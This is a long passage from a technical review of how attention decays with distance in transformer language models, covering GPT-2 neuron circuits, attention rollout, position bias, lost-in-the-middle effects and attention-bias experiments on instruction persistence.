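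The summary also can't record how often every word occurs, because six heads with 64 dimensions each can write to at most 384 dimensions, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. It works best for properties that affect many words at once, such as language, topic or style. Related topics have similar summaries because they share much of their vocabulary. For example, the average for a topology text will be close to the average for other mathematical texts unless the distinctive words have unusually large vectors.

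When a passage's vocabulary stays much the same, the exact shape of a broad kernel hardly matters, because averaging over 40 tokens gives a similar result to averaging over 60. The shape matters more just after the vocabulary changes. If a text switched from English to Spanish 30 tokens ago, an exponential kernel with a decay length of 40 tokens gives the Spanish part 53% of the weight, while one with a decay length of 60 gives it 39%. The merged kernel is therefore least accurate near such changes.

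### Finding neurons from the weights

The feed-forward network in the first layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron's input is the component of the residual stream along its own direction, and it responds strongly only when that input is high enough. To find neurons that are sensitive to the six heads, Gibson calculates $g(t)$ for every token in the vocabulary and keeps a neuron if the 20th largest value of $|g(t)|$ is above 5, so a few outlier tokens aren't enough to qualify it.

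A token with a contribution of 5 would add 5 to the neuron's input if it filled the whole context. But with a decay length of 50, a single occurrence ten places back has 1.6% of the kernel weight, so it adds only 0.08. If one token in ten has a contribution of 5 and the rest have a contribution of zero, the total averages 0.5.

A broader kernel makes that total more reliable. If the cue words are scattered at random, the total averages 0.5 at both decay lengths, but its standard deviation is 0.15 when the decay length is 50 and 0.75 when the decay length is 2. With the shorter decay length, the total would often be negligible even in a text full of cues. Slowly decaying heads suit this kind of detection because they pool weak evidence from many words.

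An earlier version of the rule used each neuron's single largest contribution and kept about 100 neurons. The appendix to Gibson's paper describes about 150, even though it leaves out neurons that reflect offensive stereotypes and those whose lists are mainly "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that don't look like normal words. The neurons cover topics such as astronomy, cooking, American football, cryptocurrency and legal statutes.

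DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, wrote the topic labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens. Some labels are much more convincing than others, so the token lists are better evidence. The list for the astronomy neuron, 508, includes "telescope", "Jupiter" and "comet". Neuron 1382 is labeled "Medical Symptoms and Conditions", but its list also includes "famous", "surprising" and "Genius". DeepSeek-R1's instructions were to tolerate a few tokens that seemed out of place, which may explain some of the poorly fitting labels.

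### The neuron for British spelling

Neuron 704 is the clearest example. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "UK", "London", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and its most negative from tokens such as "color", "center", "behavior", "Texas" and "mom". Gibson concludes that it separates Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, which therefore can't have revealed it.

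Some less obvious tokens support this reading. The fragment "recogn" is high on the positive list, while "recognize" is on the negative list. GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling but probably splits "recognise" into pieces, so the fragment is a sign of British spelling.

The neuron's input behaves much like a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Each British spelling or place name raises the total slightly, and each American one lowers it, so a single "colour" counts for much less than a steady run of British words. This would help GPT-2 predict which spelling comes next.

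Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking for a theme in the texts that activate it most. For neuron 704, the top examples in OpenWebText are mostly price lists full of "£" signs, and some automated methods have mislabeled it as a currency neuron. Price lists rank highest because of the weighted average. If "£" and British spellings each contribute 5, a price list in which every third token is "£" averages about 1.7, while British prose with one cue in ten tokens averages 0.5. The neuron also responds to ordinary British prose, but too weakly for such prose to dominate the top examples.

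Lists of the largest contributions can mislead too, because they ignore how common each token is. A token that contributes 5 but makes up 0.1% of a text adds 0.005 on average. One that contributes 0.5 and makes up 5% of the text adds 0.025, five times as much, but would never appear on the list. Weighting each contribution by the token's frequency would show which tokens contribute most to the neuron on average.

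We also can't infer a neuron's effect from what it detects. Neurons 300 and 704 respond to the same British cues, but earlier work by Gibson found that they write to the residual stream in opposite directions. They may partly cancel each other, leaving later layers with a weaker signal than either neuron produces alone.

### How accurate the approximation is

Gibson tested the circuit on 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText. At each position tested, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and measured how much the six heads contributed to each selected neuron. The median correlation between the true and predicted contributions was 0.95. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14, so the typical error was about 38% as large as the normal variation in the true contribution.

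A correlation of 0.95 would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained if the predictions had the right average and scale. The extra 4 percentage points of unexplained variance suggest a systematic error, although comparing two medians gives only a rough estimate. Gibson reports that some neurons show a small bias and has no explanation for it. The predictions are good enough to identify what most of these neurons respond to, but not to replace the exact values.

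Errors are larger in texts with an unusual mix of words. Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts, and the circuit consistently underestimates the neuron's input on the Bible, which has an abnormal share of stop words. Predictions for neuron 508 on an astronomy text are better because that text has a typical share. Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying code, or grouping texts with similar denominators and calibrating each group separately. Either should reduce the error, but the method would then need more information about the text.

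These tests cover only what the six heads contribute. A neuron's full input also includes the current token's embedding, its position vector and the outputs of the other six heads. Gibson had earlier tried to predict the full input, using simple approximations for the other heads. The predictions followed the general rise and fall of a neuron's input and tended to match when the neuron fired, but they were off by about 0.5 at individual positions. In the example above, the cues in a British text contributed only 0.5 in total, so an error of that size could hide the signal at any single position.

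Another limitation is that the query is always "the". Gibson chose it because it appears in many contexts, but most tokens in real text are different. Heads 0 and 2 seem to vary most with the query token, and head 10 gives extra attention to copies of it. When the query is "colour", for example, head 10 would give earlier uses of "colour" more weight than it does when the query is "the". The table of contributions therefore differs for each query token, but the tests don't show by how much.

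### Evidence from other methods and models

GPT-2 as a whole depends heavily on word order. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tests this by replacing the output of every head in every layer with an average that depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. On 60 ordinary prompts, this raised GPT-2's loss (its prediction error) by 2.36, about as much as shuffling the words did (2.53). Gibson's claim covers only six heads in one layer, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the bag-of-words description doesn't extend to the whole model.

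The same researchers found that order matters much less early in training. In three Pythia models, replacing all the heads in this way made almost no difference to the loss for about the first 100 training steps. Heads then became more selective about which tokens they attended to, but some kept nearly the same even attention they started with. Heads that average over many tokens may therefore be common, since a model starts out with them and keeps some. But the study measured preferences between tokens, not distances, so these heads may not have kernels like those in GPT-2.

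There is some evidence that larger models also rely on stable denominators. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes the first few dozen tokens of a document as "anchors" in Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Their content is irrelevant to the query, but their keys keep the softmax denominator at its usual level. This mechanism differs from Gibson's, because the anchors stabilise the denominator by remaining available to attention, while GPT-2's six heads do so by averaging over tokens that keep changing. The result suggests that denominators matter in Mistral-7B, but not that the model has a contextual circuit.

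### What would refute the account

Part of the account follows from GPT-2's design, since any first-layer head adds up a separate term for each token. Showing that the six heads are insensitive to small changes in word order would therefore add little evidence. The account could still be wrong in claiming that the denominators are stable, that one table of contributions works for most queries, or that the rest of the model uses the resulting average.

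The denominator claim would fail if the predictions depended heavily on the choice of calibration text. Gibson used one baseline text for the accuracy tests. If the claim is right, repeating the tests with many other ordinary prose texts as the baseline should give correlations close to 0.95 each time. If the correlations fell sharply for some texts, the six frozen numbers would describe Gibson's baseline text rather than English prose in general.

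One could test the second claim by recomputing the contributions to neuron 704 with a comma, a surname or a verb as the query. The values may change somewhat, but British words should stay at one end of the list and American words at the other. If the order changed substantially, the heads would be computing a different summary for each query, and "the" would be a special case.

The most informative test would be to run GPT-2 on ordinary text with the six heads' outputs replaced by the predicted averages. Gibson compared the predicted and true contributions but did not run this test. If the account is right, the loss should rise much less than when the outputs are replaced with a constant. If the two increases were similar, later layers would mainly be using the details that the averages leave out.

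## How decay combines across layers

An input token's influence on the model's output may not decay exponentially with distance, even if attention does in every layer. From the second layer on, a token attends to states that already contain information from other tokens. Information can therefore travel 80 tokens in two steps of 40, even though the attention weight on a token 80 places back is small in both layers.

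Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together adds up all such paths. Abnar and Zuidema proposed this calculation in 2020 and called it attention rollout. It has to allow for the residual connection as well. If a share $\lambda$ of a token's new state comes through attention and the rest stays where it was, the matrix for one layer is

$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

where $A$ is the attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token in place.

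### An example far from the start of a text

Suppose each layer passes a share of 0.3 through a kernel with weights $0.02 \times 0.98^d$, an exponential with a decay length of about 50 tokens and a mean distance of 49. One layer then reaches back $0.3 \times 49 = 14.7$ tokens on average. These averages add across layers, so twelve layers reach back about 176 tokens on average.

On average, attention moves a path traced backwards from the query in 3.6 of the twelve layers. Only 1.4% of the influence ($0.7^{12}$) stays at the query's position through all twelve layers. The table gives the share of influence that comes from a single token at each distance.

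| Distance | Weight in the kernel | Influence after twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 1.53% |
| 1 | 1.96% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.19% |
| 50 | 0.73% | 0.31% |
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.035% | 0.28% |
| 400 | 0.0006% | 0.06% |

Apart from the query token itself, influence rises with distance until about 107 tokens, then falls. Tokens more than 100 places back account for 69% of the influence, although they receive 13% of the kernel's weight.

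The 0.3 is only an illustration. With the 22.3% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, the average reach would be 131 tokens.

When each layer attends only to the most recent $W$ tokens, $L$ layers can reach at most $L(W-1)$ tokens back, according to *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026). MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is only about $W$ at any depth, because averaging dilutes information and the residual connection keeps most of it in place. *LT2* (2026) derives a similar bound. If the residual connection keeps 90% of each state, each attention step multiplies the surviving influence by 0.1, so a thousandth remains after three steps.

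However, that calculation doesn't count the ways of choosing the three layers. With a share of 0.1 per layer, 11% of the influence goes through three or more attention steps in a 12-layer model, and 87% does in a 48-layer model. Reach depends on the sum of the shares over all layers, so the horizon is independent of depth only if deeper models pass a smaller share through attention in each layer.

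### What changes near the start

The first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it can't go any further back. Suppose three tokens each attend equally to every token they can see. After one layer, each token has a third of the influence on the third token. After two layers, the first token has

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{18}$$

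or 61%, while the second has 28% and the third 11%. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%. No layer prefers the first token, but more paths end there.

The same happens with a decaying kernel. The next table shows the twelve-layer example for a query at position 200, with the kernel rescaled at each position so that its weights sum to 1.

| Positions | Weight in the kernel | Influence after twelve layers |
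|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3% | 45% |
| 51–100 | 9% | 23% |
| 101–150 | 24% | 19% |
| 151–200 | 65% | 14% |

Although the kernel favours recent tokens in every layer, the first token now has more influence (about 5% of the total) than the query token (1.5%). Most of the tokens between them have less than 1% each.

### The attention-only theory

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* treats the attention mask as a directed graph. Each token is a node, and an edge runs from one token to another if the second can attend to the first. A path through the graph takes one edge per layer, and a token's influence is the total weight of its paths to the query. The main theorems leave out the residual connection.

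The paper's decay mask is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of $m$. In a text where content has no effect, every path that covers a total distance $d$ then has about the same weight, $e^{-md}$, because the exponents add. It only remains to count the paths. With two layers and a distance of 2, a path can take steps of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so there are three. With $t+1$ layers, influence is proportional to

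$$\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-md}$$

The number of paths grows with distance while the weight of each one shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about

$$d^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

For twelve layers with a decay length of about 50, the peak is around 540 tokens back. With ALiBi's steepest standard slope, 1/2, it is 17 tokens back. In the earlier example, the residual connection reduced the distance to the peak from 540 tokens to 107 because the information stayed at the same position in most layers.

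The theorem also covers texts where content matters, but for these texts it gives the formula only up to constant factors. If content strongly favours nearby tokens, influence could still fall steadily with distance. The paper derives a similar trade-off for rotary heads that use only their slowest-turning pair and have nearly aligned queries and keys.

The paper shows that if the query and key matrices stay bounded, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. This happens because softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so every layer sends at least some small share of each token's influence to the first token, where it remains. Limiting each layer to a window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the influence concentrates on the prefix as a whole.

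The paper connects this result to attention sinks, which also form on the first token or on a shared prefix. But a sink has a high attention weight within a single layer, whereas the first token would dominate the rollout even if every layer spread its attention evenly. The theorem therefore explains why the first token is special, but not why trained heads give it half of their attention.

In small trained networks without residual connections, adding layers strengthened the preference for early positions. With residual connections, the preference no longer grew steadily with depth. Large trained models also don't collapse onto the first token, so the theory that predicts this collapse is incomplete.

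### Adding the residual connection

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the residual connection back and measure its strength in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema had simply set $\lambda$ to 1/2. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead calculate it from the lengths of the state before attention, $x$, and of the update that attention adds, $a$:

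$$\lambda = \frac{\|x+a\| + \|a\| - \|x\|}{2\,\|x+a\|}$$

This measures the update's size by averaging its length and how much it lengthens the state. If $x$ has length 10 and $a$ has length 4, $\lambda$ is 0.29 when they point the same way, 0.22 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposed. $\lambda$ is therefore small for an update that mostly cancels part of the existing state.

They isolate three forces on the rollout:

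- The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, and more so with each layer.
- A stronger residual connection shifts it towards recent tokens.
- A position scheme that favours recent tokens also shifts it towards them.

The proofs assume that later queries never give more of their attention to any opening stretch of the text than earlier queries do. The averaged attention matrices almost always satisfied this assumption, with violations in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and 0.4% for rotary models.

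Whether a model has a U-shaped profile depends on how strong each force is. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that satisfies the assumption but gives the middle token 84% of the influence.

In an infinitely deep model, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, some of each token's influence stays in place. For example, with $\lambda = 0.3$ in every layer, the share that has not moved after $T$ layers is $0.7^T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. With $\lambda = 0.3/t^2$ in layer $t$, the sum is 0.49 and 57% never moves.

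This answers the mathematical question but not quite the practical one, because any real model has finitely many layers, and so a finite sum, and the measurements don't establish what would happen to $\lambda$ if a model kept getting deeper. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies total mixing, rather than the number of layers, as the quantity to measure.

### Predicting the influence profile

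To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues needed each layer's attention matrix to reflect position more than the content of particular texts. For ALiBi models they set the content scores to zero, which leaves only the mask and the fixed slopes.

This doesn't work for rotary models, because the rotations act on the content vectors and zeroing those would remove the position signal too. Instead, the researchers calculate each token's contribution to the attention output from the attention weights and the value and output projections. They add a token's contributions over all heads, then measure how much shorter the total output would be without them, taking the output's length as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A token whose removal would make the output longer gets zero, and the remaining values are rescaled to sum to 1.

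In the earlier example, "boats leave early", the output (1.145, 0.910) has a length of 2.055 by this measure. Removing "boats" shortens it by 0.900, so "boats" gets 44% of the kernel's weight although it received 9% of the attention. "Leave" gets 24% and "early" 32%. The researchers average these kernels over many texts.

The experiments covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, each tested on three collections of text, for 30 settings in total. The Falcon, MPT and BLOOM models use ALiBi, and the Qwen and SmolLM models use rotary encoding. For each 256-token text, the experiments measured how sensitive the probability of the predicted next token was to small changes in each input embedding.

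They compared this profile with the rollout using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other.

| Rollout | Mean discrepancy, 30 settings |
|---|---|
| Attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.62 |
| Fixed mixing ($\lambda = 1/2$) | 0.60 |
| Measured mixing | 0.09 |

In a 256-token text, 0.62 corresponds to moving the influence by about 158 tokens and 0.09 to about 23. Fixed mixing did almost as badly as no residual connection because it gives attention half the weight in every layer, which is far too much in a deep model. Over 36 layers, the average path takes 18 attention steps, and almost all of the influence ends up near the start of the text.

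The ALiBi results are stronger evidence because their kernels contain nothing measured from text. The rotary kernels include average contributions from real texts, so some of their agreement could come from content. Both use mixing shares from the trained model, so neither predicts the profile from the architecture alone.

At 2,048 tokens, measured mixing was still best in all ten models, with discrepancies of 0.04 to 0.16. But in the three ALiBi models with about 7 billion parameters, its advantage over fixed mixing was at most 0.06.

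Two further checks make it less likely that the match is an artefact of the sensitivity measure. When the researchers blanked out one token at a time and recorded the change in the output, the mean discrepancy was 0.10 for measured mixing and over 0.6 for the other two. They also scaled every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the rollout correctly predicted whether influence would move towards the start or the end, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

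The predicted sizes of the changes were much less accurate. In MPT-7B, the prediction was that weakening attention would raise the influence of the last 26 tokens by 8.9 percentage points, but the measured increase was 1.6. The prediction keeps the original attention patterns, whereas in the real model a change in one layer alters what later layers attend to.

### What rollouts leave out

A rollout treats attention weights as fixed and tracks only the information that moves through them. But a token can also affect the output by changing where other tokens attend. In an induction head, the token before a match helps determine which key the query selects, and the product of attention matrices doesn't capture that effect.

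Averaging over texts also hides attention that depends on content. A head may attend from a pronoun to the name it refers to, 150 tokens back. Since the name is in a different place in each text, the average spreads this attention thinly over many positions. An averaged rollout can therefore show little influence from a region that is essential to some predictions.

The rollout also leaves out feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Both can change how tokens rank by contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2, and so alter the next layer's input and attention weights. The close match suggests that these effects largely average out across ordinary texts, but they may not average out within a particular text.

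Rollout weights are also never negative. Two paths that carry opposite vectors add up in a rollout, although in the model they would cancel.

### Influence and the middle of the context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models several documents and a question about one of them. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document was near the beginning or the end and lower when it was in the middle. This is called the lost-in-the-middle effect, and a U-shaped influence profile is an obvious possible cause.

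In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the cause is present before training. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token attends almost equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final state of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model responds to changes at each position in 2,048 tokens. The response was high at both ends and low in the middle, and it was nearly the same without rotary encoding. After training, the ratio of the highest response to the lowest was about 1,000, up from about 100.

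This is good evidence that a U-shape requires neither learned decay nor rotary encoding. It is weaker evidence for what Chowdhury calls a dead zone, whose influence shrinks factorially with depth, because the factorial formula describes a model without residual connections. With residual connections, some paths take only one or two attention steps and reach the middle easily. In a twelve-layer model with even attention and a share of 0.3, a token halfway through a long text has 26% of the influence it would have if all tokens counted equally.

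The trained model also differed from the untrained one in ways that the theory doesn't cover. Its region of high influence at the end covered the last 10% to 15% of the text, and sharp peaks appeared at the boundaries when Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents. So training had added routes into the middle of the context, even though the U-shape remained.

None of this proves that the influence profile causes the loss of accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that link to future work. They measured average influence on the next token in ordinary text, where the middle may seldom matter. Tokens in the middle could have little influence on average, and a model could still retrieve a fact from them when a question requires it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against the related assumption that text in the middle is unused because it is hard to use.

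Dream-7B, a diffusion model with no causal mask, offers a partial test of whether the mask gives early tokens their advantage. Its tokens can attend in both directions. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that it found the relevant document perfectly at every position in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer contexts, accuracy was higher near the response but not at the start. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from the mask, but one model that also differs in its training can't establish it.

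*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on school mathematics problems surrounded by other material. When the problem was in the middle of an 8,000-token context, accuracy was 4% for a Qwen model, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 40% for Kimi K2.5. Adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem was only at the end. Adding the copy in the middle instead raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92% but left Qwen at 4%.

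The recovery is consistent with recent tokens having more influence, but it could also arise because models have learned to look for the task at the end of the prompt, where it usually is. Such a habit could come from training data. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, small networks with position encodings became worse at retrieving from the middle when the answers in their training data were usually at the first or last position. With unbiased data, this happened only in deep networks with rotary encoding.

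Further training can also weaken the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on long texts. At first, the model had the most difficulty with facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This difficulty fell substantially as training continued. A causal mask and residual connections therefore don't fully determine how badly a model uses the middle of its context.

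## Does the decay limit what a model can use?

Low attention to distant text could make a model use that text less well. But the model may also have learned to give distant words little attention because they seldom help to predict the next one. A correlation between attention and performance can't separate these two explanations. Experiments that change the attention, or the text that competes for it, are more likely to separate them.

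### More attention for function words

Dangal and Shakya, who found that average attention drops steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens, also tested whether shifting attention helps. They suspected that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) act as relays, collecting information from nearby text and making it available to later tokens. If so, extra attention to function words should help a model use text further back.

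One experiment added a fixed bias to the attention score of every function word, in every layer and head. The largest bias was 2, which multiplies the ratio of a function word's weight to a content word's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. At a distance of five tokens, average attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Predictions did not improve overall. In GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, no gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the fall in average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour rather than limiting it.

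The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Both LLaMA models were run with only two random seeds, and all the models were base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. The researchers checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had little effect on attention at longer distances. The results are also hard to interpret because they are given in percentage points of "degradation", which the paper defines only for attention weights.

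Even at a distance of five tokens, the change was oddly small. If a head gives function words 30% of its attention, adding a bias of 2 to their scores should raise that to 76%, as long as its other scores stay the same. OPT's starting value in the check, 0.0113, matches its average over all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included content words.

A more basic problem is that the bias adds the same amount to function words at every distance, so it doesn't target the decay. In the first layer, the ratio between the weights on a function word 5 tokens back and one 80 tokens back stays the same. The bias also takes attention away from content words at every distance, including any names or facts that the prediction needs. A bias that grew with distance would test the effect of the decay more directly.

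Adding new function words worked better than adding attention to existing ones. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries, GPT-2's probability for the target word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted the same number of random content words. They suggest that function words help through the information that accumulates in their states, and a new comma adds another state where this can happen. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so the difference in position could also explain the result.

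### Recalling one fact among four

Dangal and Shakya also gave models four sentences about people with invented names and then asked for one of the names. The sentence with the target name came third, followed by 10 to 80 tokens of filler, the fourth sentence and the question. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Average attention at 80 tokens, relative to 5 | Success at 10 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
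|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 18% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

The paper concludes that a model's rate of decay does not predict its recall, and presents OPT's lead over LLaMA as the strongest evidence. This seems to be a mistake, because OPT's attention decays more slowly than LLaMA's. If decay did limit recall, OPT should have better recall at 80 tokens, as it does. GPT-2 has the fastest decay and the worst recall, although it scores below chance even at 10 tokens. The three models also differ in size and training, so their results neither establish a link between decay and recall nor count against one.

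The rise in success with distance is harder to reconcile with the idea that decay limits recall. Both larger models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although their average attention was far lower at 80. The layout may explain this, because a longer gap also puts the target farther from the competing fact that follows it.

### Distance without competition

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, kept a fact's position fixed and changed the text around it. The fact was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the prompt ended with the same sentence, cut off before the number. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The fact was placed at a random depth, so it was often thousands of tokens back.

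Distance alone therefore doesn't stop a small model from retrieving a fact. When Liu filled the same positions with other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Competition for attention may explain part of this drop. But at 32,000 tokens, an average of 50 filler statements gave the same noun a different code, so the text no longer determined the right answer. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, the five models tested still scored 97% to 100%.

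Liu also measured the share of attention that the fact received from the eight heads that had attended to it most in a short context. The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. When the text had no contradictory statements, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not change the attention, so these figures don't show that losing attention caused the errors.

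Another test separates the effect of distance from that of dilution. Liu hid the neutral filler from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, so the fact stayed just as far away but the filler could no longer take attention from it. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 96% to 99% with the filler visible to about 50% with it hidden. Dilution by neutral text can't have been the obstacle, since removing it lowered accuracy. Liu's explanation is that training doesn't include such long gaps between positions. An experiment that changes attention can therefore lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the decay.

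### How quickly a prompt's influence fades

Retrieving a fact on request differs from being influenced by earlier text throughout. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured the gap between the model's states at matching positions. Since the later text is identical, any gap must come from the prompts. Some pairs of prompts differed by one word, while others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences.

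The gap shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens after the prompt. The table gives the average exponent $\alpha$ over the four kinds of pair.

| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Deepest layer measured, untrained | Deepest layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
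| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

The effect of the prompt fades faster in trained models than in untrained ones. Between 16 and 1,024 tokens, a decay exponent of 0.36 leaves 22% of the gap, and an exponent of 0.66 leaves 6%. The rate barely depended on how much the prompts differed. In the deepest layer measured in trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for unrelated sentences.

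In Pythia-160m, the deeper layers began to lose the prompt faster between training steps 128 and 512. The first layer's exponent stayed at its untrained value until step 1,000, so a learned preference for recent tokens in that layer did not start this fading. The exponent had risen by step 4,000, when the first layer's attention had become less even. Attention sinks also appeared only after step 1,000.

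Xiang proves that in models with bounded attention scores, the gap between states must eventually shrink at least as fast as $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors. For trained models, the bound takes effect only at lengths far beyond those tested, so it doesn't explain the measured exponents. In the first layer, however, the gap directly matches attention. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt swung about 30% above and below its $1/t$ decline, and the gap followed these swings.

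In deeper layers, a later token may attend to the prompt itself (direct influence) or to a token after the prompt whose state carries information from the prompt (relayed influence). In untrained Pythia-160m, relayed influence made up 73% to 97% of the squared gap at long distances in layers 2 to 11, and it hardly faded. After training, its share fell to between 41% and 56%.

In the trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so their sum can shrink faster than either part. For example, if parts of 6 and −2 shrink to 3 and −1.5, their sum drops from 4 to 1.5. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part decayed with an exponent of about 0.4, the relayed part with about 0.2, and their sum with about 0.6.

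Attention to the prompt is therefore a poor measure of the prompt's influence. In an untrained model, it misses the influence relayed through other tokens. In a trained model, much of the attention goes to sinks within the prompt that carry no information specific to that prompt.

### Cancelling dilution

Xiang then changed the attention. With $n$ tokens in view and a prompt of $P$ tokens, equal attention gives the prompt a share of $P/n$, which shrinks as the text grows. To offset this, Xiang added $\log(n/P)$ to the scores of the prompt tokens, leaving out the first. If all the other scores are equal and the bias covers the whole prompt, each prompt token then counts as $n/P$ ordinary tokens and the prompt as a whole counts as $n$. Its share becomes

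$$\frac{n}{n + (n - P)} = \frac{n}{2n - P}$$

With 1,000 tokens in view, the bias raises a 28-token prompt's share of attention from 2.8% to 51%. It keeps that share steady, but far above what the prompt would normally get in a long text.

In untrained Pythia-160m, the full bias lowered the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06 in the deepest layer measured, so the prompt's trace hardly faded. The next table gives results for the trained model with weaker versions of the bias. As a control, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch of text directly after the prompt.

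| Strength of bias | Exponent, bias on prompt | Rise in perplexity | Exponent, control | Rise in perplexity, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The control makes it unlikely that the prompt's trace lasts longer merely because the bias disrupts the model, so the result is good causal evidence that the shrinking share of attention makes the trace fade. Adjusting the bias separately for each head stopped the fading entirely, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, so we can learn little from that version about how the model normally works.

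Perplexity rose with the strength of the bias, so a longer-lasting trace did not improve predictions. This is probably because the text after the prompt was unrelated to it. Such text is easier to predict when the prompt has less influence.

### Keeping an instruction in force

An instruction is a better test of whether fading does harm, because the model should follow it however long the reply becomes. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. The share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% without a bias to 94% with the half-strength bias. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

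The gain came with a drawback in the larger model, where the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this text was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended, because the test forced it to continue to a fixed length.

In conversations where replies could end naturally, the larger model stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of cases without a bias and 91% with a quarter-strength bias. With only 32 conversations per condition, the difference could be due to chance. A constant bias of the same average size reached 88%, and it did as well as the growing bias in the single-reply test. The instruction seems to benefit from extra attention whether or not the amount is matched to dilution.

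### Why more attention helped in one case only

The two sets of results are compatible because increasing attention to a token helps only if its value-output vector carries information that the prediction needs and the model doesn't already have. Dangal and Shakya increased attention to every comma and preposition in ordinary prose, where nearby words already supply most of the information needed to predict the next word. Xiang increased attention to the only tokens that contained the request for French.

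Even there, the model can draw on its own reply as well as the prompt. Once a reply has begun in French, its words make more French likely. When Xiang let models write freely from prompts in different languages, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text more than 80% of the time after 512 tokens. By then, the classifier could no longer detect smaller differences between prompts, such as a changed detail or a paraphrase.

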